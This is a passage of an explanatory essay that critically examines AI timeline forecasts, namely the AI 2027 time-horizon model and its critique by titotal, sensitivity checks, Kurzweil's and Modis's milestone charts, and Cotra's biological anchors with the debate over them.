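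Lifland's inputs for this method are below. A working year is 2,000 hours, so a working month is about 167 hours.

| Input | Lifland's median (80% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes (no interval) | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement between measured trends |
| Type of growth | 45% exponential, 45% superexponential, 10% slower than exponential | Judgement |
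| Change from one doubling to the next, if growth isn't exponential | 10% (no interval) | Judgement |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgement |
| Making it fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgement, using price trends |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress once it exists | 8.5x (2.5x to 40x) | Judgement |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |

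Only the first row is a measurement. The doubling time is the next closest to one, because METR had found doubling times of 7 months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise between the longest record and the newest data. They disagreed most about the horizon needed. Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months, about an eightieth of Lifland's figure, because METR's own human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes.

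Lifland gives more weight to the other method, benchmarks and gaps. It begins with when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that METR also uses in its time-horizon suite. Saturation means a score of 1.5, which Lifland and Jurkovic think is about what the best human expert could reach in eight hours. Seven gaps separate that system from a superhuman coder, and each forecaster estimated how many months crossing each gap would take at the 2024 pace of progress.

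| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

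The forecasters almost agree on the first gap, which they calculated from METR's trend, but for the other six combined, FutureSearch's total is 62 months, Lifland's is 24.5 and Jurkovic's is 16.6. For one of the six, cost and speed, they could use data on how quickly AI gets cheaper. They had less data for the other five and estimated them much less rigorously. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that removing one kind of help would add 1 to 18 months, multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is vaguer still, and then took 10% to 50% of the result because earlier gaps would have covered part of it. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges and adopted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months, saying it "seems roughly right".

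Each forecaster then adjusted for factors outside both models, such as geopolitics. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives the resulting medians as 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. The medians span five years, although the forecasters had the same METR data and used mostly the same equations.

### From inputs to a date

The program draws a random value for each uncertain input from the forecaster's distribution, picks a type of growth according to the stated probabilities, and calculates how many months of progress at the 2024 pace remain. It then converts these into calendar months, which are fewer because better AI speeds up AI research. The forecast is the median date from thousands of runs.

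The conversion assumes that half of AI progress comes from compute, which AI doesn't speed up, and half from algorithms. In the published code, algorithmic progress runs at

V = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^s,

where s is the share of the journey already covered, m₀ is today's speed-up (about 1.1) and m₁ is the speed-up from a superhuman coder (8.5 for Lifland). Overall progress runs at the average of V and 1. Halfway through, V is 3.06 and overall progress is about twice as fast as in 2024.

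A reader can roughly reproduce the result by hand from Lifland's medians. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 73 months, and cost and speed add 4 more. The speed-up formula compresses these 77 months into about 40, which gives a date in mid-2028. On the superexponential curve, the same doublings take 37 months, and the date after the same adjustments is the end of 2026. Lifland's full simulation for this method gave a median between the two, August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

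The speed-ups apply to every type of growth, so even the "exponential" case bends upward on METR's chart. The speed-ups matter just as much in the benchmarks-and-gaps method. When the critic titotal ran the original version of that simulation without them, Lifland's median came out four years later.

### Why the starting point hardly matters

If growth is superexponential, Lifland and Jurkovic make each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the next 0.81T, and so on, so n doublings take

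T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T(1 − 0.9^n).

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time for n doublings never exceeds 10T. With T at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. A curve that starts in March 2025 therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028.

Going from 1 hour to a working month takes 7.4 doublings, which take about 24 months on the superexponential curve, compared with 33 months if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months. Starting from 1 second instead adds 11.8 doublings, because the horizon is 3,600 times shorter. These would add 53 months at a constant doubling time, for a total of 86, but they add only 15 on the superexponential curve, for a total of 39.

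The time until the curve reaches infinity is the doubling time T divided by the rate at which doublings shrink. At 5% shrinkage it would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30. The curve reaches the required horizon before that, by 10T × 0.9^n if the shrinkage is 10%. The starting horizon and the required horizon affect only n, the number of doublings between them, so once n is large they have little effect on the date.

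The effect is clear in the case of Lifland and Jurkovic, whose required horizons differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. This difference moves the date by 28 months with exponential growth, before any speed-ups, but by only 8 months with superexponential growth. So in nearly half of Lifland's simulations, the date depended mainly on two numbers: a doubling time chosen from a wide range, and a 10% figure that had no data behind it and, in the first version, no uncertainty.

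### The critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He objects most strongly to the superexponential curve. To show how little the curve's starting point mattered, he described a Reddit user's experiment that changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The equation gave a complex number for the horizon in 2030, because the curve had passed infinity by then.

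He found the reasons for the curve weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had offered four:

- Companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this argues the other way. If GPT-4 was ready months before its release and newer models come out at once, the real time between them was longer than the chart shows, so growth was slower.
- Doubling gets easier, because a two-month project requires few skills that a one-month project doesn't. On their curve, going from one month to two takes about 63% as long as going from one day to two. titotal doubted that this would hold for language models, which learn from examples, since there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.
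- Horizons had recently grown faster. This rested on a few data points, and it could equally mean a new, faster exponential or a one-time gain.
- An AI better than people at everything should have an infinite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves weren't sure that this was true under METR's definition, or that it would matter at the horizons they were forecasting.

None of the four gives a reason for 10% rather than 5% or 15%. The second comes closest because it has some bearing on how quickly the doublings should get easier.

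titotal also ran the model backwards. The speed-up formula implied that AI was multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress by about 0.6 in 2022, so that AI tools would have been slowing research down. Progress in 2025 would then have been about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3% to 30%. Once titotal included the speed-ups, the median superexponential curve missed METR's past data badly.

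In the other method, titotal found that the simulation never used a curve fit described in the write-up. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, with a guessed ceiling of about 2.0, and it predicted saturation in 2026. The simulation instead used each forecaster's own range of saturation dates, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. When titotal fitted the curve without a guessed ceiling, it implied that scores had already nearly stopped rising. He first said that the write-up hid the substitution, then found the forecasters' ranges in one of its tables and apologised, though he still thought most readers would assume that the model used the fit.

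The *AI 2027* website also showed a curve of time horizons that didn't come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the simulation used 10%. The graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the text of the scenario, had shared versions of this graph as evidence that new models were following the forecast. Lifland then plotted simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the scenario's date, and agreed that the published curve wasn't representative of them.

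titotal ended with six curves that he thought a forecaster could defend from METR's data. He didn't endorse any of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic's requirement) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland's requirement) |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
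| A gentler superexponential fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Some of these stories need a reason to ignore part of the data, such as the earliest points. Two other curves that he fitted to the whole record are more informative, because each had three adjustable numbers and they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, the superexponential equation, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and 8.4% shrinkage, gave an infinite horizon, while his gentler alternative gave a horizon of a few months.

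### The replies

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment within days. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors, and agreed that the graph was misleading, that the argument about release dates was wrong, and that the RE-Bench part of the model fitted badly with the rest. But they kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland had put 45% on superexponential growth because he found the arguments for it plausible. They wrote that even someone who ruled out such growth but accepted the rest of the model should give more than a 10% chance to superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They described their model as the least bad one available, and thought that where no data existed, a best guess was better than leaving a factor out.

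Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the critique but thought it held a forecast to the standards of a physics model. He argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when powerful AI arrives, so the alternative to a rough model is a guess with no model. He agreed that the forecast expressed too little uncertainty and that the speed-up formula needed reworking. He also agreed that the nanosecond test showed a fault, since he thought superexponential growth should start only once AI can do tasks that take at least a few minutes. But he didn't think it was worth designing the curves to match the past, because the effect they describe lies mostly in the future.

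On that last point, events favoured titotal. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traced the poor match with past data largely to a bug. Lifland had meant the formula to interpolate the gain above 1, so that

V = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^s.

With his medians, V at the halfway point is then 1.87 instead of 3.06, and it can't fall below 1 in the past. The bug had made the median date about 9 months too early. By the hand calculation above, the corrected formula turns 77 months of progress into about 50 calendar months instead of 40, a similar shift. A check against the past, which Lifland and Jurkovic had not run before publication, would have exposed the bug. But it didn't settle every dispute about the curve. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched METR's old data much better and the exponential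 one matched it worse, which the authors called luck.

Lifland also answered the point about starting values in the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He argued that the length of a doubling depends on how capable the AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings take 4.5 months at a 1-hour horizon and each is 10% shorter than the last, then a doubling at a 1-second horizon took 15.6 months, and going from 1 second to a working month takes more than 11 years. This makes the model consistent and removes the absurd result of the nanosecond test. But the forecast then depends on how fast horizons are doubling at one particular horizon, which is the quantity that is hardest to estimate from METR's recent data.

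The authors defended superexponential growth more strongly than they had in April. They now wished they had given it more than 45%, mainly because of the argument from infinite horizons. If METR defines a task's length by how long people take, an AI that outperforms people at every length has an infinite horizon, and reaching that with finite compute requires growth to be faster than exponential at some point. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland guessed, from his experience of coding, that it starts at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of each doubling without looking at what his answers implied, his estimates suggested that the model's curve accelerates too much at short horizons.

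### How far the date has moved, and why

Lifland first changed the model in May 2025, before titotal published. The critic Peter Johnson, who also received $500, had suggested or inspired all the changes, which together moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change added 13 months. It modeled research effort more carefully, so that each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. Giving superexponential growth a chance of starting later, as horizons got longer, added 5 months. Uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software added 3 months and uncertainty about the 10% shrinkage added 1, while raising the share of progress from software subtracted 1.

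Fixing the speed-up bug then moved the median to November 2029, for a total shift of 27 months. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had dropped from about 55% to about 30%. None of these changes came from a new measurement of an AI system. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, rightly says that revisions of this size are normal in a young field. But the original 80% interval for the date did not account for the possibility of such errors in the model.

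At the end of December 2025 the group replaced the model. In the new model, horizons grow with effective compute instead of directly with time, and each doubling takes a median of 8% fewer orders of magnitude of additional effective compute than the last. The new model also forecasts a different milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Horizons still help to set the date, because the model uses them to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

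According to AI Productivity (2026), the group's next update, for the first quarter of 2026, moved its headline median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's own from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of the three reasons was new data, from a switch to METR's newer task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that August, moved the dates slightly earlier again, and the group felt somewhat more confident because its modelling and evidence had improved.

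Dates from these versions are hard to compare because the milestone also changed. Even so, Lifland's overall forecast, adjusted for factors outside the models, was 2030 in the spring of 2025, and his median a year later was mid-2030. In between, his model's medians ranged from 2027 to 2032. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, likewise describe their changes of view as gradual. They also changed the model's website to start with Kokotajlo's parameters instead of Lifland's, to reduce public confusion. Before the first-quarter update, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians in the same model were more than two years apart.

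### Running a sensitivity check

A sensitivity check shows which inputs a forecast depends on. A reader can run one on a model like this with only a spreadsheet and the formulas above.

1. Write down every input, with its source and its range, and try to reproduce the published date. If the arithmetic gives something else, find out why before going further. titotal found the misleading graph this way.
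2. Change one input at a time, first to the low end of the forecaster's own range and then to the high end, and keep the others at their medians.
3. Change the curve and repeat the previous step, because an input that hardly matters on one curve can dominate on another.
4. Try an extreme value, such as a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and ask whether the answer makes sense.
5. Start the model from earlier data and see whether it arrives at the present on time.

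The table shows steps 2 and 3 for Lifland's inputs. It gives the months needed to reach the required horizon, before adjusting for AI speed-ups and cost.

| Change | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| None (15 minutes to 10 years, first doubling 4.5 months) | 37 | 73 |
| Start at 1 minute | 40 | 91 |
| Require 1 month | 28 | 42 |
| Require 1,200 years | 41 | 104 |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 21 | 41 |
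| First doubling takes 9 months | 74 | 147 |
| Each doubling 5% shorter, not 10% | 51 | |
| Each doubling 15% shorter, not 10% | 28 | |

Lifland's longest estimate of the required horizon, the length of task a superhuman coder must manage, is 14,400 times his shortest. Going from the shortest to the longest changes the forecast date by 62 months if growth is exponential, but by only 13 if it is superexponential. The doubling time affects the date more than anything else in both cases, so a better estimate of the current doubling time would do the most to narrow the forecast. Knowing the required horizon exactly would help much less, unless growth turns out to be exponential.

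The assumed speed-up also affects the date. With the corrected formula, the exponential case falls from 77 months to 63 if a superhuman coder multiplies algorithmic progress by 2.5, the low end of Lifland's range, and to 39 if the multiplier is 40.

Changing one input at a time can miss a fault in the equations. *The practical value of flawed models* describes running the public code with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero, out of distrust of that curve, but without noticing how strangely the curve behaved. The nanosecond test exposed this behavior by pushing an input far outside its usual range.

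The test for step 5 uses GPT-3, which dates from mid-2020 and has an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds on METR's chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15 minutes in February 2025, about 57 months and 8.8 doublings later. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, that growth would have taken 40 months. The superexponential curve, extended backwards with each earlier doubling taking longer, gives 69 months. If GPT-3's true horizon was 4 seconds, an error of the usual size for METR's data, the superexponential figure falls to 58 months, almost exactly the actual time. The exponential curve would match only if GPT-3's horizon was about 0.14 seconds. So the 4.5-month rate can't have held over the whole period, and a forecaster who uses it for an exponential has to explain why the faster recent pace will last. The test supports the superexponential curve less than it seems to, because METR tested GPT-3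 on a different kind of task from the later models, and Lifland himself doubts that a 2-second horizon means anything.

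## Telling a data-based projection from a story with numbers

A forecast can contain many numbers and still get its conclusion from what the forecaster already believed. The timeline model by Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, has a range for almost every input, but the date it produces depends mainly on judgement. Five questions help to show how much a forecast depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

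### Five questions to ask of a trend line

1. Could the data have come out so as to move the line? If no possible measurement would have changed the forecast, the measurements are decoration. METR's line does well here, because a run of weak models would have flattened it. Aschenbrenner's figure for algorithmic gains up to GPT-4 does badly, since he multiplied a rate by the time elapsed and no test of GPT-4 could have altered the result.
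2. Did the forecaster choose the points before the curve? Anyone with a curve in mind tends to notice the events that lie on it and overlook the rest. A selection rule written down in advance prevents this, even if the rule is crude.
3. Does the height of each point come from something other than the conclusion? A point computed from a trend will always confirm the trend. The same goes for a point placed by asking how advanced a system seems, if that impression also produced the forecast.
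4. Does the forecaster state the linking assumption, and has anyone tested it? The line forecasts only the quantity on the chart, so without this step it has no bearing on AGI.
5. Would someone with a different story have drawn another line through the same data just as confidently? titotal's six curves reached the same milestone at dates from mid-2026 to never. When that can happen, something other than the data chose the curve, and the forecaster should say what it was.

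Few forecasts pass or fail all five, so projection and story are better seen as two ends of a scale. A forecast of the time horizon METR will measure in six months, on the same tasks, is close to the projection end. A date for the end of the human era, extrapolated from a list of historical turning points, is at the story end. *AI 2027* lies between them because its starting point is measured, its doubling time is partly measured and its target level is a guess. If a forecast depends on all its steps, it can't be closer to the projection end than its weakest step.

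A story can still be true, and it can be useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan. Planners prepare for one because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability. A trend line doesn't have to give the right year to be useful for this kind of planning.

### Linking assumptions

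Most of what is story rather than data usually comes in at the fourth question. The roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* is a clear example. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, extended a graph of computing power, and projected that supercomputers would match the brain by about 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, so computing power grew faster than he projected. He also expected human-level AI around 2010, but it did not arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, retells the case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as imagined dialogues, and calls the step from a brain's worth of computation to a working mind a "massive non-sequitur leap".

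*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an older example. The historian Henry Adams generalised the rate at which coal extraction doubled into a "Law of Acceleration" and applied it to human thought, although his figures were evidence only about coal. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The modern versions sound more reasonable because they plot a quantity closer to the outcome. For example, the claim that enough effective compute makes a PhD-level worker assumes that more compute keeps raising the scores by which people judge AI models, that those scores reflect what a job demands, and that the compute needed is about five more orders of magnitude rather than three or eight. The claim also describes only the end point, so no result along the way can count against it. A forecaster could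 fix this by stating in advance what one, two and three more orders of magnitude should bring, in terms a stranger could check.

Another common assumption is that a system with a one-month time horizon can automate research. Such a system still fails half of its month-long tasks. If a research project consists of six such tasks, each depending on the one before, and nobody checks the work, the system has a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶) of finishing. If a person can easily spot and fix failed tasks, the same system might finish most projects. The date of automated research therefore depends on how easily people can check the work and how much of research divides into tasks with clear criteria for success, and METR's chart has no data on either.

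Forecasters fill this gap with judgement, so Jurkovic could require 1.5 months and Lifland 10 years. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote the text of *AI 2027*, doubts that AI would need horizons of years, because people can split most projects into shorter tasks, and a chain of employees who each stay at a company for less than a year can still do valuable work. He reports that the AI Futures team guesses a few weeks to a few months, and warns that the equivalent on METR's chart might be a totally different number.

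One way to test such a link is to apply it to shorter horizons, where data already exist. If a one-month horizon would let AI do half of all month-long research tasks, an eight-hour horizon should let it do half of the research tasks that take a working day. METR's published estimates passed eight hours in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues propose two separate warning signs, AI that completes multiweek software projects alone and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Tracking both would show whether the second follows from the first.

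### Charts of accelerating milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is associated with the most famous chart of this kind. According to Fisher and Severini, he places the formation of life, the emergence of brains capable of abstract thought and the beginnings of human technology on one curve, which ends in the mid-2040s with what he calls the Singularity, a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but he argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones, each on a steeper S-curve, and that together they produce constant exponential growth. He calls this the "Law of Accelerating Returns".

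The best-known version of the chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next event, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Critics object that Kurzweil selected the events. The objection is strong even if he selected them honestly, because people remember the recent past in detail and the distant past in large blocks. Suppose a historian lists one turning point from each scale of time: 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the points form a straight line that runs toward zero at the present day. A historian with the same habit in the year 1500 would have drawn the same line and concluded that history was about to reach its climax. This chart would therefore look the same whether or not history had accelerated.

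In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Theodore Modis (2025) tried to make the method more objective by collecting 128 milestones, mainly from Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar*, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, a list Modis compiled with a colleague, and 25 events suggested by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He then merged the milestones into 14 clusters, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. Pooling lists removes one person's quirks but not a habit that all the compilers share, and a chatbot trained on other people's histories probably shares it too.

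His vertical axis is a bigger problem. He wanted to plot the complexity that each milestone added to the human world, which nobody can measure. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 14 were equally important. The complexity added is then

ΔC = I / ΔT,

where I is a constant and ΔT is the gap to the next milestone. The height of every point therefore comes entirely from the dates. Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve, the growth rate of an S-curve, to these heights and got an R² of 0.985. The curve peaks between the Internet and AI, so he forecasts that complexity will soon start to decline and that the next comparable milestone will come in 2050–2052.

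That forecast mostly repeats the last gap between milestones. His 2002 study dated the Internet milestone to 1995, 28 years before 2023, and the new forecast is 27 to 29 years after 2023. A bell curve is almost flat near its peak, so the next gap it predicts is much like the latest one. Modis acknowledges that the milestones before the Renaissance barely affect the fit, so a handful of recent dates determine where the peak falls. If he had dated AI to 2012 instead of 2023, because neural networks took over image recognition that year, the last gap would have been 17 years, the final point would have been 65% higher, and the peak would probably have moved into the future.

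Modis earlier expected the next milestone around 2033 and named AI as a candidate. He now counts AI as having arrived ten years sooner, so events can change his forecast, but only after he decides which events count. Kurzweil and Modis start from the same kind of list, yet Kurzweil finds an explosion in the 2040s and Modis finds a peak at about the present. Fisher and Severini argue that much disagreement about AI's future is about the history of technological change, and these two charts fit that description well.

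### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra made a far more careful forecast for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might transform the world. She estimated how much effective compute it would take to train a transformative system and how fast effective compute was growing. She then calculated when training runs would grow from the largest of the time, such as GPT-3's, to the required size.

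Nobody knew how much computation training transformative AI would require, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, her "anchors". Several assume a neural network about as large as the human brain that has to learn tasks lasting anywhere from seconds to years. The most extreme is the evolution anchor. According to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, it estimates that all animals, from the first ones with neurons to modern humans, did more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP of computation. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a single probability distribution. Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, gives the report's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

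Each of Cotra's anchors is a linking assumption written as a number. A reader who finds one absurd can set its weight to zero and recalculate, which nobody can do with Aschenbrenner's school grades. Cotra's method therefore does better on the fourth question, although she had no way to test the assumptions.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he says the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a graph, and if either of the others is unknown, the predicted date is unreliable however carefully someone extends the graph.

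To support this, he notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about it. He adds that averaging several anchors doesn't help if each compares the wrong things, since "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you".

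Yudkowsky's other main point is that a forecaster can't treat errors in both directions as equally likely. Cotra's estimates assumed methods that people already knew, and knowledge usually grows, so the true compute requirement should turn out lower. He noted that her median was 30 years away, which is what AI forecasts always give, according to a half-serious rule credited to Charles Platt. He also suspected that her estimate of algorithmic progress, a halving of compute costs every two to three years, was loose enough to produce whatever date felt reasonable. If it were right, he argued, someone using only methods from before the Transformer could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute. He was right to doubt that, because Gundlach and colleagues have since compared the Transformer with the LSTM and found a far larger gap, even in training runs 100,000 times smaller than GPT-2's.

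Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report didn't depend on anyone using today's methods. If brute force makes transformative AI affordable by a certain date, someone will probably have built it by then, using brute force or a cheaper method, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date. He wrote on his blog Cold Takes that Cotra mostly agreed with him about the report's weaknesses and how best to use it. He also denied that the method automatically gave 30 years, since his own median was 40 years and some readers of the same report had medians of 15 or less.

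Yudkowsky argued that the upper limit holds only if the brute-force route works at all, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. The two men therefore disagreed about whether more compute would keep producing more ability, which no amount of work on the compute trend could settle. Cotra had also weakened the case for a limit, because she thought some of her assumptions made the dates too late and others too early, and she recommended reading the result as a rough central estimate.

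### What the retrospectives found

It is too early to score a median of 2052, but five years of data have made it possible to check the inputs. Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 report card, which graded Tom Davidson's version of the model. Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would grow and how fast compute would get cheaper. But they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, whereas Epoch AI's figures give 10.7x. Most of the difference comes from algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 1.3x a year and Epoch AI found improved by 3.0x. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030.

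The growth rate matters so much because the model has to cross a long distance, which Alexander describes as about twelve OOMs. At 3.6x a year, or 0.56 OOMs, that takes 22 years, and at 10.7x, or 1.03 OOMs, it takes 12. An anchor that is wrong by a whole OOM moves the date by only 1.8 years at the slower rate. Cotra's model is more complicated than this division, but the proportions explain why the arguments about strange anchors mostly missed the input that mattered, the growth rate.

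Cotra had flagged that input herself, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source covered six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The compute needed to match the 2012 model had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. She assumed a slower rate for her forecast, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on the abilities a transformative system needs. Alexander thinks progress was faster at the frontier, because researchers had already made the easy gains on the old task but still had plenty left at the frontier.

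The correction also needs an error bar, because Epoch AI's 3.0x is an estimate, as Cotra's 1.3x was. Nearly all of the later estimates are above hers, so it is fairly clear that her figure was too low, though we can't be as sure by how much.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified the deeper problem before these retrospectives. He wrote that the model treated the price of compute and algorithmic efficiency as single values when they should have been distributions. Cotra's forecast therefore included a lot of uncertainty about the compute requirement but effectively none about the rates. Her final range was wide, but it didn't account for the error that turned out to matter most, and she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had also warned that the complicated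 model might depend on just one or two parameters, and had mentioned, almost as an aside, that there was little evidence for the one behind this error.

Alexander concludes that the method was basically sound, because compute did drive progress, no new paradigm overturned the trend, and correcting one number would have brought the date close to current forecasts. He adds that the odd anchors hardly matter, since the highest and lowest cancel out and leave the plausible one in the middle.

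*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes most of this. It argues that over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor belongs to nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems had no bearing on how humans evolved. It compares the cancelling anchors to an economist's growth forecast that allows for the return of Christ at one end and helpful aliens at the other. Nobody would trust the middle of that range just because the ends balance. The post also counts the reasoning models of 2024 as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they sped up progress without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. One commenter replied that reasoning gave the field about two years of progress with little extra training compute, but left the long-run importance of training compute unchanged.

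The point about cancellation is right. Extreme anchors can cancel in the median and still shape the early and late ends of the distribution, and Cotra's 10% by 2031 comes from the early end. The post's final verdict, "Ajeya was wrong, and Eliezer was right", needs more qualification. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but he offered few numbers beyond a half-serious even bet on 2030. Crox could correct Cotra's forecast in 2025 because Cotra had written down every input, including the one that was wrong.

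### Made-up numbers, for and against

Alexander made the general case for this much earlier, in the Slate Star Codex post *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). He claims that an invented number usually carries some information and that a better one is rarely available. Someone who declines to guess will still make a decision, using an estimate that nobody can see or criticise. A person who puts a computer's monthly chance of breaking down at 5%, when it is really 20%, is still much better informed than someone who says it might or might not break down.

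His best example is a breast-cancer test. In the standard version of the problem, 1% of the women tested have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. A woman with a positive result then has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors say about 80%. Suppose a doctor has forgotten the 1% and has to guess. If she guesses 3%, Bayes' theorem gives 20%. If she guesses 10%, ten times too high, it gives 48%, which is still much closer to the right answer than 80% is. Correct arithmetic on a bad input can beat skilled judgement, because people often combine the inputs badly. Rough numbers also let other people find the input they disagree with, change it and see how the answer changes.

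The main complaint against using invented numbers is false precision. In the comments on Alexander's post, James Goulding said that listeners who hear "a fairly small chance" understand that the speaker hasn't looked into it, while "0.05" sounds like it came from a technical manual. A bare number also doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it. Alexander agreed that people should label invented numbers as invented, and should avoid them where the false precision does more harm than the arithmetic does good. Another commenter suggested making up the numbers more than once and distrusting any answer that changes too much.

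Sometimes that check rules out a single answer. A commenter on the *Contra Alexander* post once had to estimate how large the market for carbon-fibre car parts would be in ten years. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. The commenter reported this and gave the client a flowchart of possible developments instead of a figure.

Multiplying rough guesses works well when the errors are independent and every factor measures the right thing. If five inputs are each off by about a factor of two, independent errors typically leave the product off by a factor of less than five. The *Contra Alexander* post shows what happens when errors point the same way, using its own estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States. The estimate was ten times too low because it assumed too many salespeople per dealership and too little time per sale, and both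 mistakes lowered the answer. The errors in Cotra's growth rates also mostly pointed the same way. Yudkowsky's complaint about all the anchors was that one factor measured the wrong thing, which averaging cannot fix.

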